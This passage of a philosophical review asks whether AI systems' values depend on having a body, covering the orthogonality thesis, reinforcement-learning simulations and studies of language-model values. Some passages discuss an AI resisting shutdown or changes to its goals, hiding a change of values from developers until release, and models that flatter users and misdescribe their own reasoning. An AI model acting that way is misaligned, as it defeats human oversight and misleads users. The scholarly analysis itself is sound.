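These conditions explain why an agent would face moral questions, but not how it would answer them. Cruz lists deception and open conflict among the ways to settle a dispute over resources. A robot that secretly drained the reservoir at night would still be taking the farmer into account. The second condition also depends on what the agent can do. People need partners because nobody can do much alone. A machine that could do all its neighbours' work faster would have less reason to care what they thought of it.

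If the argument succeeds, it counts against the confinement claim. The three conditions don't involve hands, hunger or descent from apes, and they would hold equally for reasoning wolves or Martians. So Cruz starts from embodiment but arrives at values that any social agent would share, whereas the confinement claim requires values to differ between species.

Cruz also replies to Bostrom that an intelligence too unlike ours "will not seem like intelligence to us". The main example is dogs, which Cruz ranks second only to humans because they fit so well into human social life, even though bonobos, dolphins and grey parrots have serious cognitive advantages over them. If fitting in is part of what "intelligent" means, then intelligent AIs will share our outlook by definition. But we can't predict from this definition what people will build. A machine that ran a power grid, planned better than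 its engineers and took no interest in people might not count as intelligent in this sense, but the engineers would still have to deal with it.

Cruz is more convincing when he grants that an AI with bizarre goals is logically possible but says that the constraints real agents face make it unlikely. Evidence could support or count against the second claim.

Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar idea into a proposal for designers. Suppose someone tells a powerful AI to solve climate change, and it considers getting rid of the human race. The usual response is to look for a better way to specify the goal. Cannon would prefer an AI that never saw this as a solution, because the same things were relevant to it as to us. The reasoning has two stages:

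1. What an entity values depends on what is relevant to it, and what is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.
2. Beings of a similar kind will therefore have similar values, and an AI as similar to us as possible would share ours.

Cannon considers a being similar if it has a body, exists in physical and social surroundings, uses tools to extend its abilities, and has to keep itself alive.

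Even if values are a function of the kind of being, different beings could have the same values, just as 3 and −3 have the same square. So it doesn't follow that an AI *must* resemble us to share our values. Cannon concedes that resemblance might not be enough either, pointing out that human beings are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons. Cannon also sees a drawback in making AI more like us, since it would lose advantages such as tirelessness, which are part of why people want it.

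Another drawback is that an AI which had to keep itself alive could become a rival to people. It might need the same electricity or materials as its makers, and it would have its own reason to resist being switched off. However, having something to lose could also help it understand people better.

### Agar's argument turned on machines

Agar's book against radical enhancement criticised four transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits. One of them, Hughes, still rejects Agar's fear of enhanced humans, but argues in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026) that the same fear is reasonable when applied to machine minds.

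Hughes thinks continuity distinguishes enhanced humans from superintelligent machines. He imagines a woman who gets a brain implant for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing. At each step she is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes, gets sick and grieves, so she keeps the relationships and vulnerabilities that connect her with other people. A superintelligent machine would have no such history. Hughes thinks the range of possible machine minds is far larger than the range mammalian evolution has explored, so an elephant with enhanced intelligence would be more likely to fit into human society than a machine would.

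Hughes therefore recommends a "conservative immigration policy" for machines. A democratic state would examine the values and behaviour of any machine mind that had interests of its own, and expand the machine's legal status as it earned trust. The state would admit a being if it was prepared to live with others in rough equality, under moral codes that each side could understand.

Hughes and Cruz both infer a machine's values from its situation, but they focus on different parts of it. Cruz looks at what the machine would share with us, such as scarce resources and a common culture, while Hughes looks at what it would lack, such as a mammalian ancestry and a human family. Neither has a general rule for deciding which features determine an agent's values, and without one, embodiment supports either prediction.

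Developers train language models mainly on human writing rather than picking minds at random, so the size of the space of possible minds doesn't settle whether the models' values will be foreign to ours. Hughes's policy doesn't depend on the prediction that they will be. He says that caution is justified because we don't know what machine minds are and their builders admit that they don't either. Ignorance about the machines' values is a good reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence that those values are foreign.

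He also expects some machine minds to qualify for citizenship. If a machine can come to accept moral codes that people understand, being built differently has not limited it to values that people cannot share.

### Machines that are not alive

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) starts from autopoiesis, the self-production that enactivists use to explain why things matter to organisms. Jaeger argues that an organism's first goal is to go on existing, which nobody gave it, while an algorithm's goals always come from someone else, such as the programmer who wrote its instructions or chose its training data. In Jaeger's view, a language model is carrying out the task its makers set, which is to find patterns in text and complete phrases, even if it seems to act freely.

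Jaeger thinks that putting the program into a robot would not help. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that many different programs can run on the same machine. A cell has no such separation. Its genes encode the enzymes it needs to read and copy those same genes. The enzymes work only when folded into the right shape, which depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger accepts that a computer could simulate self-production to some extent, but says that current AI does not attempt it. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

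This argument explains well how a bacterium differs from a program. It is less clear that a goal can't be an agent's own if it came from outside. A nun may have her vocation because of a teacher she admired at nine, but we don't usually say that the vocation is the teacher's. Jaeger could answer that the nun's goals are her own because she is a living thing that maintains itself. But Jaeger would then have to connect keeping a body alive with devoting one's life to God, and enactivists have had trouble doing that.

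Jaeger counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so a machine without goals of its own could not be generally intelligent, however much it could do. But Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and can choose between tasks without direct human intervention. Such a program might well count as an agent under a weaker definition, and we could then ask what it values.

Heylighen agrees that AI systems do not produce or maintain themselves. If a data centre loses electricity, the AI stops and does nothing to get it back. Heylighen traces animals' fights for dominance to ancestors that competed for food and mates. Developers and users, by contrast, select AI systems for usefulness, so Heylighen expects these systems to be too eager to please rather than hungry for power. On this account, AI systems have "acquired preferences" and lack the inherent values of living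 things.

The acquired preferences come from people. A language model first learns to predict the next words in a very large collection of human documents. People then rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answers they prefer. Heylighen argues that writers mostly express views that their readers find acceptable, so a model that learns how people write also learns what they approve of. Such a model will continue the words "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong".

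If this is right, a system without a body can learn something like human values from the words of people who have bodies. Harry Collins similarly held that Sacks's patient Madeleine learned from conversation much that she could not learn through her own body. Heylighen would add that a language model does not care about what it has learned. But a preference learned from others can still be a value, since people learn most of their honesty from other people.

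A better reason for doubt is that human writing contains many different values. Crime novels and court reports are full of plans for murder and theft, though Heylighen thinks public documents are very unlikely to contain them. The most plausible next sentence in a thriller narrated by a contract killer may not be a decent one. A model trained on all this learns how both saints and murderers talk, and its later training and the user's prompt determine which of them it will resemble. Training on human writing can therefore explain why a model can express human values, but not why it would hold to any of them.

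### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

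Bostrom accepts that bodies and evolution shape the values of living things. He would not be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury and its young, because it would have evolved too. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, so it could be much less like us than the alien. Bostrom thinks that even the minds of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

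He makes some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis draws support from Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact and still want only paperclips. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate action by themselves. A strong enough desire for paperclips could override those beliefs, or an agent could be extremely intelligent without ever forming them.

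Hume's view also supports Confinement, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. An agent might be able to start with any goal and then be unable to reason its way out of it. The orthogonality thesis does conflict with Universality, because it allows values that do not come from a body's needs.

Bostrom also argues that artificial agents have a reason to prevent changes to their final goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, can expect fewer of them if its goal later changes. He lists exceptions. An agent might have the final goal of becoming more compassionate, or it might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal because nobody would make deals with it otherwise.

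Some moral realists think that anyone who fully understands a moral truth is moved to act on it. An online essay, *the domain of orthogonality*, argues that if they are right, a large part of Bostrom's range of combinations of intelligence and goals is impossible. Bostrom answers that a machine could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths. This is more plausible if that faculty is separate from planning ability, as an ear for music is from skill at engineering. If understanding morality takes only the general ability to follow arguments and imagine other people's lives, it is harder to see how a superintelligent machine could lack it.

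Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, questions the line between having a goal and reasoning about it. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves many questions open, such as whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold a sheet of paper. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine would have to leave some paper in the world and some people to use the clips. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, so the machine would have to work out what its goal was. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for the most coherent combination of beliefs and aims, as people do when they ask what they really want.

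If so, intelligence affects final goals, at least complicated ones, and Petersen concludes that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows. But coherence alone isn't enough to make an agent ethical. Petersen discusses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Reasoning might help this Caligula decide what suffering is without making him want less of it.

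### The frame problem

Heylighen's objection to the orthogonality thesis is that real intelligence depends on values. It uses the *frame problem*, which is the difficulty of working out what is relevant to a decision without examining everything that might be. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could consider them all.

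Animals avoid the problem because their vicarious selectors, such as taste and pain, direct their attention to what matters for survival. Heylighen thinks language models avoid it because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible, and plausible continuations are usually sensible and decent. A model that designs a paperclip factory will not suggest human flesh as a raw material. If a developer forces an AI to judge every step only by how many paperclips it yields, then on Heylighen's account the AI loses the concerns that kept its search manageable. If it tries to remove every obstacle to its plan, it will have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and software bugs, and it will never finish.

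The numbers mean that an agent cannot examine every possibility, but it doesn't follow that it needs human values in order to ignore most of them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 with no aim except to win. It looked some way ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were, and later programs have learned to make such estimates by playing against themselves. Heylighen answers that such shortcuts tend to work only in one area. That is true of chess programs, but a language model has broad knowledge of what usually matters in factories, courtrooms and kitchens. An agent can use such knowledge without sharing the concerns behind it, as a confidence trickster does when he exploits what his victims care about.

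Many ambitious people have gained power without planning for every possible obstacle, and a machine with a single goal would not need a complete list of obstacles either.

Heylighen's argument works better as a claim about what is likely. A system that gets its abilities from human writing will probably pick up human concerns too. This does not contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. It also does not imply that a model's values will improve as it becomes more intelligent. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out that language models are far more capable than those of three years ago but still flatter their users and give misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Heylighen can explain the flattery, because people like it and developers train models to please people. But that explanation attributes the flattery to what training rewards, and developers could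 reward something else.

### Competition among machines

In December 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a keynote talk in San Diego about a future with a very large number of competing AIs. A common worry is that competition would eliminate every value except the drive to get more resources. Millidge replied that human values came from fierce competition. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours cooperation. Cooperation gives cheats an opportunity, so selection also favours anger at cheats. Societies then put the results into words such as "justice" and "honour", which children must learn. Artificial agents in a similar situation might develop similar values.

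This resembles Cruz's argument, but Millidge is more specific about when it works. The agents must be roughly equal in power, be able to gain by trading, meet repeatedly, and remember who cheated. Their computing power must also be limited, because an agent that could calculate every time whether stealing would benefit it would have no use for a rule against stealing.

Millidge admits that AIs may not meet these conditions. One AI could become more powerful than all the others combined. If AIs could read one another's internal states, deception might become impossible, and the values that guard against it would be unnecessary. AIs might also merge, which human trading partners cannot do, making it unclear how many agents there were.

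Readers who commented on the transcript raised a more basic difficulty. One distinguished between caring about a friend for her own sake and cooperating with her while it is useful. Someone who is only cooperating will betray her when circumstances change. Another doubted that trust and affection among machines would extend to people, since humans cooperate very well with one another and this has done little for other animals. Millidge accepted that cooperation might be a common outcome without involving humans or producing the values we think of as good. So competition may lead machines to behave in familiar, cooperative ways, but a policy of being honest while it is useful is a different value from that of the cashier who runs after a customer with his twenty pounds.

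Bodies also play very little part in the argument. The agents' conduct depends on whom they deal with and how often, so two agents with nothing physical in common could learn the same lessons.

### An AI that reads Street

All these predictions compare machines' values with human values, as though human values were a settled standard. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that evolutionary debunking arguments, such as Street's, put that standard in doubt. If natural selection gave us our values regardless of whether they were correct, it is not obvious that we should pass them on to machines.

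An argument of this kind may affect only some values. Suppose people are biased against digital minds because their ancestors never had a chance to cooperate with one. Then a plan to align AI with everyone's preferences except those of digital minds may have no good justification for the exception. Dale and Saad say that developers have to decide how much weight to give such arguments, but they do not claim that the arguments are sound.

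The arguments could also change an AI's values after its developers thought they had finished. Dale and Saad consider an AI that has learned to reject prejudice against other species because the prejudice comes from our tribal past. It might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. This could happen even if the reasoning was bad, as long as the AI found it persuasive.

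Hiding the arguments from the AI would probably fail. Their premises are scattered through human writing about evolution and ethics, and a capable system could reconstruct the arguments from them. It might even notice that someone had removed the arguments and infer that they were good. But an AI that changed its values in response to every such argument would not stay aligned for long. If developers try to teach it which arguments to accept, it may learn the wrong lesson from the examples, or conceal a change of mind until they have released it.

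The whole discussion assumes that an artificial agent could reason its way out of its starting values, which it could not do if Confinement is true. Dale and Saad present such a change as a risk to prepare for, and they have no case where it has happened. Heylighen mentions that in present language models, training fixes the numbers that determine how the model responds, and a conversation does not alter them. So a user might talk a model out of speciesism and find that the speciesism had returned in a new conversation. For the change to last, the model would need to keep a record of the argument, or its developers would need to train it further.

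### What to expect of existing models

Existing language models are not quite what most of these writers had in mind. Cruz was writing about machines with bodies and the full range of human intelligence, and Hughes's policy is for machines with interests of their own. Still, each view makes some results more likely than others:

| View | What it suggests about language models | What would count against it |
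|---|---|---|
| Cruz, Cannon | Without bodies, they share our values only loosely | Bodiless models whose values match people's about as well as people's match one another's |
| Hughes | Any values they have are likely to be foreign to us | Standing preferences that fall within the human range |
| Jaeger | They have no goals beyond those that people give them | Stable preferences that nobody intended and that persist against instructions |
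| Heylighen | They make human-like judgments that vary with context, and do not care about survival for its own sake | Consistent preferences that no human writing would explain |
| Bostrom | Their values depend on how people built and trained them | A loss of general ability whenever training makes their goals less human |

The row for Bostrom goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible and predicts almost nothing about a particular machine. He suggests other ways to predict a machine's goals. One is to ask what its designers intended and whether they were competent enough to achieve it. Another is inheritance, since a digital copy of a human brain might keep the original person's motives. Training on human writing is a much looser kind of inheritance, but it gives some reason to expect familiar values.

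Another method is to look for goals that would be useful whatever the machine's other goals were. A machine with a long task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own existence. So an AI that tried to stay running would not by itself refute Heylighen, who denies only that it has an inborn drive to survive. An experimenter would have to test whether the AI still tried to stay running when doing so didn't help with its task.

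Heylighen and Bostrom could therefore agree that a model trained on human writing will probably start with fairly human values. They disagree about what would happen if its developers then trained it only to make paperclips. Heylighen expects the model to become less creative and intelligent, even at making paperclips, whereas on Bostrom's view it could want nothing else and still be as intelligent as before.

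## What simulated agents with bodily needs come to value

Cruz and Hughes disagree about which parts of an agent's situation produce its values, and they can only imagine the machines they argue about. Experimenters can test the question on a small scale in computer simulations, where they can change an agent's needs or surroundings and keep everything else the same. In these simulations, a body is a few numbers, such as an energy level, with rules for how they rise and fall.

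Most of this work uses *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The simulations differ mainly in where the reward comes from.

### Inherited standards and learned behaviour

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early simulation in which evolution supplied the agents' rewards. The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks, programs that turn inputs into outputs through adjustable connections. The action network used what the agent sensed to choose a move, and the evaluation network used the same information to score how good the situation was.

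Each agent inherited an evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, and a starting action network, which changed with experience. When the evaluation network's score rose, the agent became more likely to repeat the move it had just made, and when the score fell, less likely. An agent that gave a high score to standing beside a carnivore would therefore learn to approach carnivores, and would probably die before it had many offspring. Selection could thus favour evaluation networks that suited the agents' bodies, without anyone telling the agents that plants were good.

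Ackley and Littman reported few statistics, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted an average of 1,075 time steps. Those that only learned lasted 1,015, and those that only evolved lasted 837, slightly less than the 864 for agents that moved at random. Evolution therefore added little to learning, but it had very little time to work because each trial stopped after 2,000 steps.

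Two effects appeared in Ackley and Littman's runs, which lasted for millions of steps. One was the *Baldwin effect*, in which behaviour that agents first had to learn gradually became innate. Early agents had to learn to approach plants, for example, but their descendants did so from birth. The other was *shielding*. Once agents were born with good behaviour, a bad evaluation network did them little harm, so selection no longer removed it. An agent could then behave well from birth even though its standards would have taught it to behave badly. Shielding complicates the case for Origin, the step that derives an agent's values from its body and environment, because selection keeps an agent's standards in line with its needs only while its behaviour depends on those standards.

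Standards that suit one need can also conflict with another. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, simulated agents that could decide when to mate. When energy was the only source of reward, the agents learned to lose interest in mating. Adding a separate reward for mating solved the problem.

### The best reward for a particular learner

An obvious way to design a reward is to pay the agent for exactly what counts as success, such as eating or having offspring. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is often a poor choice. They define the *optimal reward function* as the one that leads a given learner to the highest average fitness over a set of environments. With slightly simplified notation, the definition is:

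r* = arg max over r ∈ C of 𝔼[F(h)], with e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the learner, including its memory, its way of learning and its lifespan.
- r is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the agent experiences, and C is the set of reward functions that A could have.
- e is an environment, drawn at random according to the probabilities P.
- h is the history of one lifetime, which A produces by learning from r in e.
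- F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, for example the number of meals eaten.
- 𝔼 is the average over environments and lifetimes, and "arg max" picks the r that makes this average largest.

An experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) shows how the best reward can differ from fitness. An agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raises its fitness and drinking doesn't, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions compared, the best gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Only reward functions that penalised thirst did better than the best one based on eating alone. But if the penalty was too large, the agent spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

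Changing the environment can change the best reward. In another experiment, food was inside two boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the prey escaped. In one version, the boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food until halfway through. The best rewards that Singh and colleagues found were:

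| Agent's situation | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

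A box is half-open just after the agent opens it, so the rewards in both columns favour opening boxes, even though opening a box adds nothing to fitness by itself. An agent with the rewards in the right-hand column plays with empty boxes for the first half of its life and is ready when the food arrives. The advantage of opening a box when both are closed is 0.12 in the first version and 0.04 in the second. The search covered 54,000 reward functions on a coarse scale, so small differences between the columns may not mean much.

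The learner's limits matter too. In a third experiment, a simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which the bird can't see until it gets there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The bird plans ahead, but it assumes that what it currently senses is all it needs to know, so it keeps expecting worms where it found them before.

A simulated bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 61. With the best reward function, the bird ate 409. That function gave much more weight to doing things the bird had not done recently (0.989) than to eating (0.147). In effect, the bird needed a reward for novelty to make up for its poor memory, and a bird that could remember which corridors it had already searched could do without it.

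This result is a problem for the claim that values derive from body and environment, because a better memory would change the best reward without changing the bird's hunger or its corridors. A defender of the claim can count memory as part of the body, since animals remember with their brains. But then "body" includes how an agent thinks, and under this broader definition two agents with the same physical needs may have different bodies. It would also be less surprising, under this definition, if reasoning changed what an agent valued.

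### Reward as the satisfaction of a need

The neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin define reward directly in terms of the body's needs. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), an agent has internal variables such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a *set-point*, or ideal level. Its *drive* is the distance of these variables from their set-points, and reward is the fall in drive:

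D(H) = (Σᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(before) − D(after)

Here H is the agent's whole internal state, hᵢ is the level of variable i, and sᵢ is its set-point. n and m determine how quickly drive grows as the variables move away from their set-points. If there is only one variable and both n and m are 1, drive is the distance from the set-point.

Suppose one agent regulates only its energy and another only its temperature. Each eats a bowl of hot soup, which provides 20 units of energy and warms the agent by one degree.

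| | Agent that needs food | Agent that needs cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Set-point | 100 units | 37 °C |
| Level before the soup | 60 units | 39 °C |
| Level after the soup | 80 units | 40 °C |
| Drive before | 40 | 2 |
| Drive after | 20 | 3 |
| Reward | 20 | −1 |

The first agent will learn to seek soup and the second to avoid it. But the first agent's reward also depends on how hungry it is. If its energy is already 95, the soup raises it to 115, its drive rises from 5 to 15, and the reward is −10. So the same event can be good or bad for agents with identical bodies, or for one agent at different times.

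An agent with both needs has to trade one against the other. If one degree counts the same as one unit of energy, the soup lowers its total drive from 42 to 23 and is rewarding. If a degree counts for 30 units, the total rises from 100 to 110 and the soup is punishing. The theory doesn't specify the exchange rate. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets the set-points and the two exponents, and presumably it could set the exchange rate too. But knowing what an agent needs doesn't tell us how it ranks one good thing against another, which is much of what we want to know about its values.

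Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent which collects as much reward as possible keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it cares less about later rewards than earlier ones. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, total reward over an unlimited future is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

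The agent can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing later drives. Without discounting, the rewards over T steps would add up to D₀ − D_T, regardless of the drives in between. An agent could starve for a month without lowering its total reward, provided that it ate on the last day.

This gives a precise form to Damasio's idea that feelings reflect how well the body is regulating itself. But animals have to estimate what food and drink will do for them, and they can be wrong. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but had no interest in one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that animals judge the benefit by taste and smell, which would also explain why they like saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

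To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for especially tasty food that doesn't depend on need. The simulated agent then keeps eating until its energy is above the set-point, which reasonably describes how some people eat snacks. But if a theorist can add a bonus whenever behaviour departs from need, the theory can fit any preference. It restricts what an agent could find rewarding only if there are limits on which bonuses can be added.

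### Feeling a partner's hunger

The simulated agents so far care only about their own condition. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied what it would take for such an agent to help another. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which one capuchin monkey could pass food through a mesh to another. One agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it on. Its partner can only wait. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

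1. In the *none* condition, the possessor senses and regulates only its own energy.
2. In the *cognitive* condition, it can also observe its partner's energy.
3. In the *affective* condition, it can't observe its partner's energy, but its partner's drive adds to its own.
4. In the *full* condition, it can observe its partner's energy, and its partner's drive adds to its own.

In the affective and full conditions, the possessor's total drive is

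D = D(possessor) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5.

In two of the simulations, each agent's drive is the square of its energy's distance from a set-point of 0, and food raises energy by 0.1. When the drives are linked, the agent holding the food adds half of its partner's drive to its own, and its reward is the drop in that total. If the holder is at −0.2 and its partner is at −0.6, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.22. Eating the food lowers the total to 0.19, for a reward of 0.03. Passing it lowers the total to 0.165, for a reward of 0.055, so the holder does better by sharing. Without the link, eating would still earn 0.03, but passing would earn nothing.

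Possessors learned to share in the affective and full conditions, but not in the none and cognitive conditions. In the affective condition, they passed food often, whether or not their partner needed it, while in the full condition they passed more when their partner was low on energy. The results were similar when the possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and when both agents could move around a field and sometimes had accidents that left them unable to move. Without the link, agents in the field did not learn to rescue each other, even though each might later need the same help.

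Real animals can't read one another's energy levels, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an outward expression that depended on its internal state. The possessor learned to work out its own state from its own expression, then applied the same decoding to its partner. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the corridor, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
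|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, using the partner's expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, using the decoded state | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, using the partner's expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, using the decoded state | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set-point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so possessors in the cognitive condition must have rarely, if ever, fed their partners. Knowing about a partner's need did not give them a reason to relieve it.

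The result follows largely from the design, since a possessor has little reason to feed its partner unless it is rewarded for the partner's welfare. Yoshida and Man also chose the value of w. If w were 0.1 in the example above, passing the food would earn only 0.011, and the possessor would eat it. If w were negative, the possessor would gain from its partner's hunger. These agents would have the same body and need for food, so the need alone does not determine whether an agent is kind, indifferent or cruel.

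The decoder works because both agents express their states in the same way, as members of one species might. An agent that applied it to a partner with different expressions would often misjudge what the partner needed. This somewhat supports the idea that sharing a body makes it easier to share concerns. But the agent could presumably learn the partner's expressions if it had some way to find out what they meant, as people learn that a purring cat is usually content.

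### Rewards the agents cannot question

The simulations support a modest version of Origin, since changing only what an agent needs changes what it learns to seek. In the homeostatic simulations, however, the researchers assumed the link between need and reward and wrote it into the program. The experiments by Singh and colleagues are better evidence for this link, because a search found that rewarding an agent for drinking or opening boxes helped it to eat.

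The simulations give less support to the idea that each species has its own values. The best reward changed with the timing of the food, and would change with the quality of the learner's memory. Agents with the same physical needs can therefore do best with different rewards. Agents with different bodies could also end up with similar rewards. For example, a taste for novelty would help almost any forgetful creature whose food kept moving, whatever it ate.

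An experimenter can also write a reward that serves no bodily need. A program could reward an agent for every pebble it moved to the far end of a beach, and the agent would learn to move pebbles. This fits Bostrom's view that an artificial agent could have almost any final goal. A defender of Universality, which extends the confinement claim to all agents, can reply that the goal belongs to the programmer rather than the agent. But the programmer also chose the set-points of the hungry agents, so by that standard their desire for food isn't their own either.

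The simulations provide the least evidence about Confinement, the step according to which reflection can't lead an agent outside its value frame. Ackley and Littman's agents kept the same evaluation network for life, but they had no capacity for reflection, which might have changed it. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated entities whose reward functions changed without outside intervention, and they gave up a harmful behaviour that had once been rewarding. This is a kind of revision, but the entities did not discuss the behaviour or consider reasons for giving it up.

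The woman with diabetes did consider reasons, and she would refuse a pill that restored her old priorities. A simulated agent that could plan might also predict that cake would make it ill, and leave the cake alone, but its reward for eating cake would stay the same. It has likes and dislikes but no way to think about whether they are worth having, so it could not endorse them or refuse the pill.

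## What measurements of language models show

A simulated agent with an energy level has needs but cannot think about them. A language model does not feel hunger or pain, but it has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who do, and it can state, defend and criticize a value. If an agent needs a human body to acquire human values, language models should lack those values or get them badly wrong. If each kind of agent is limited to its own range of values, the models' values should fall outside the human range.

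Researchers have looked for these values in what models say about words, their conversations with users, their answers to questionnaires, and what they do when breaking a promise would help them finish a task. Most of the models studied came out between 2022 and early 2026, and the leading developers have since released stronger ones, so the findings may already be out of date.

### What text teaches about bodies

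In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated words on qualities such as how pleasant or exciting they are. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each thing through the senses and through actions of the hand, foot, mouth and other parts of the body. Xu and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Google the same questions, including GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023).

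The models matched people best on qualities that involve neither the senses nor movement, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. Models also trained on images did better on features related to sight. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), calls what models learn about sensation and movement from language alone "impoverished", but suggests that language may be enough for learning about emotion.

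Language models have no bodies, yet how good or bad things feel is among the things they recover best. This is a difficulty for Origin, the step that derives values from the body and its surroundings, because Damasio traces feeling to the regulation of the body. The likely reason for the result is that people often write about grief and delight but seldom about which muscles they use to open a jar.

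Rating a word correctly is very different from valuing anything. If a model rates "torture" as very unpleasant, the rating accurately describes how people feel about torture, but it can't show whether the model would do anything to prevent it.

Models also differ from people in how they handle abstract concepts like *justice*, which matter more to ethics than concrete objects do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats with 21 models two experiments in which people listed the properties that an abstract concept brought to mind. It reports a large and consistent gap between what people and models base such concepts on. But in two of Google's Gemma 3 models, a tool that separates a network's activity into simpler features found some that correspond to the senses and movement, to inner states and to social life. The models seem to have picked up some of this information without using it as people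 do.

A language model has learned from text without having any needs like the hunger and loneliness that Sacks's patient Madeleine could feel while people read to her.

### Values in everyday conversations

The largest study of what a model says to real users is *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept about 308,000 in which Claude's answer involved some judgement, and had another Claude model label the values each answer expressed.

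"Values in the Wild" reports 3,307 values that Claude expressed in conversations with users. The most common were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Other values depended on the subject. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. Claude strongly supported the values that users expressed in 28.2% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6%, and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. A few answers expressed dominance or amorality, probably because users had found ways around Claude's training.

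All of these are human values, though the list describes a good employee more than a whole person. That is roughly what Heylighen predicted for systems that developers and customers select for usefulness. The method was unlikely to find nonhuman values, because a model trained on human writing chose the labels and would probably have given any value without a human name the name of the closest human value.

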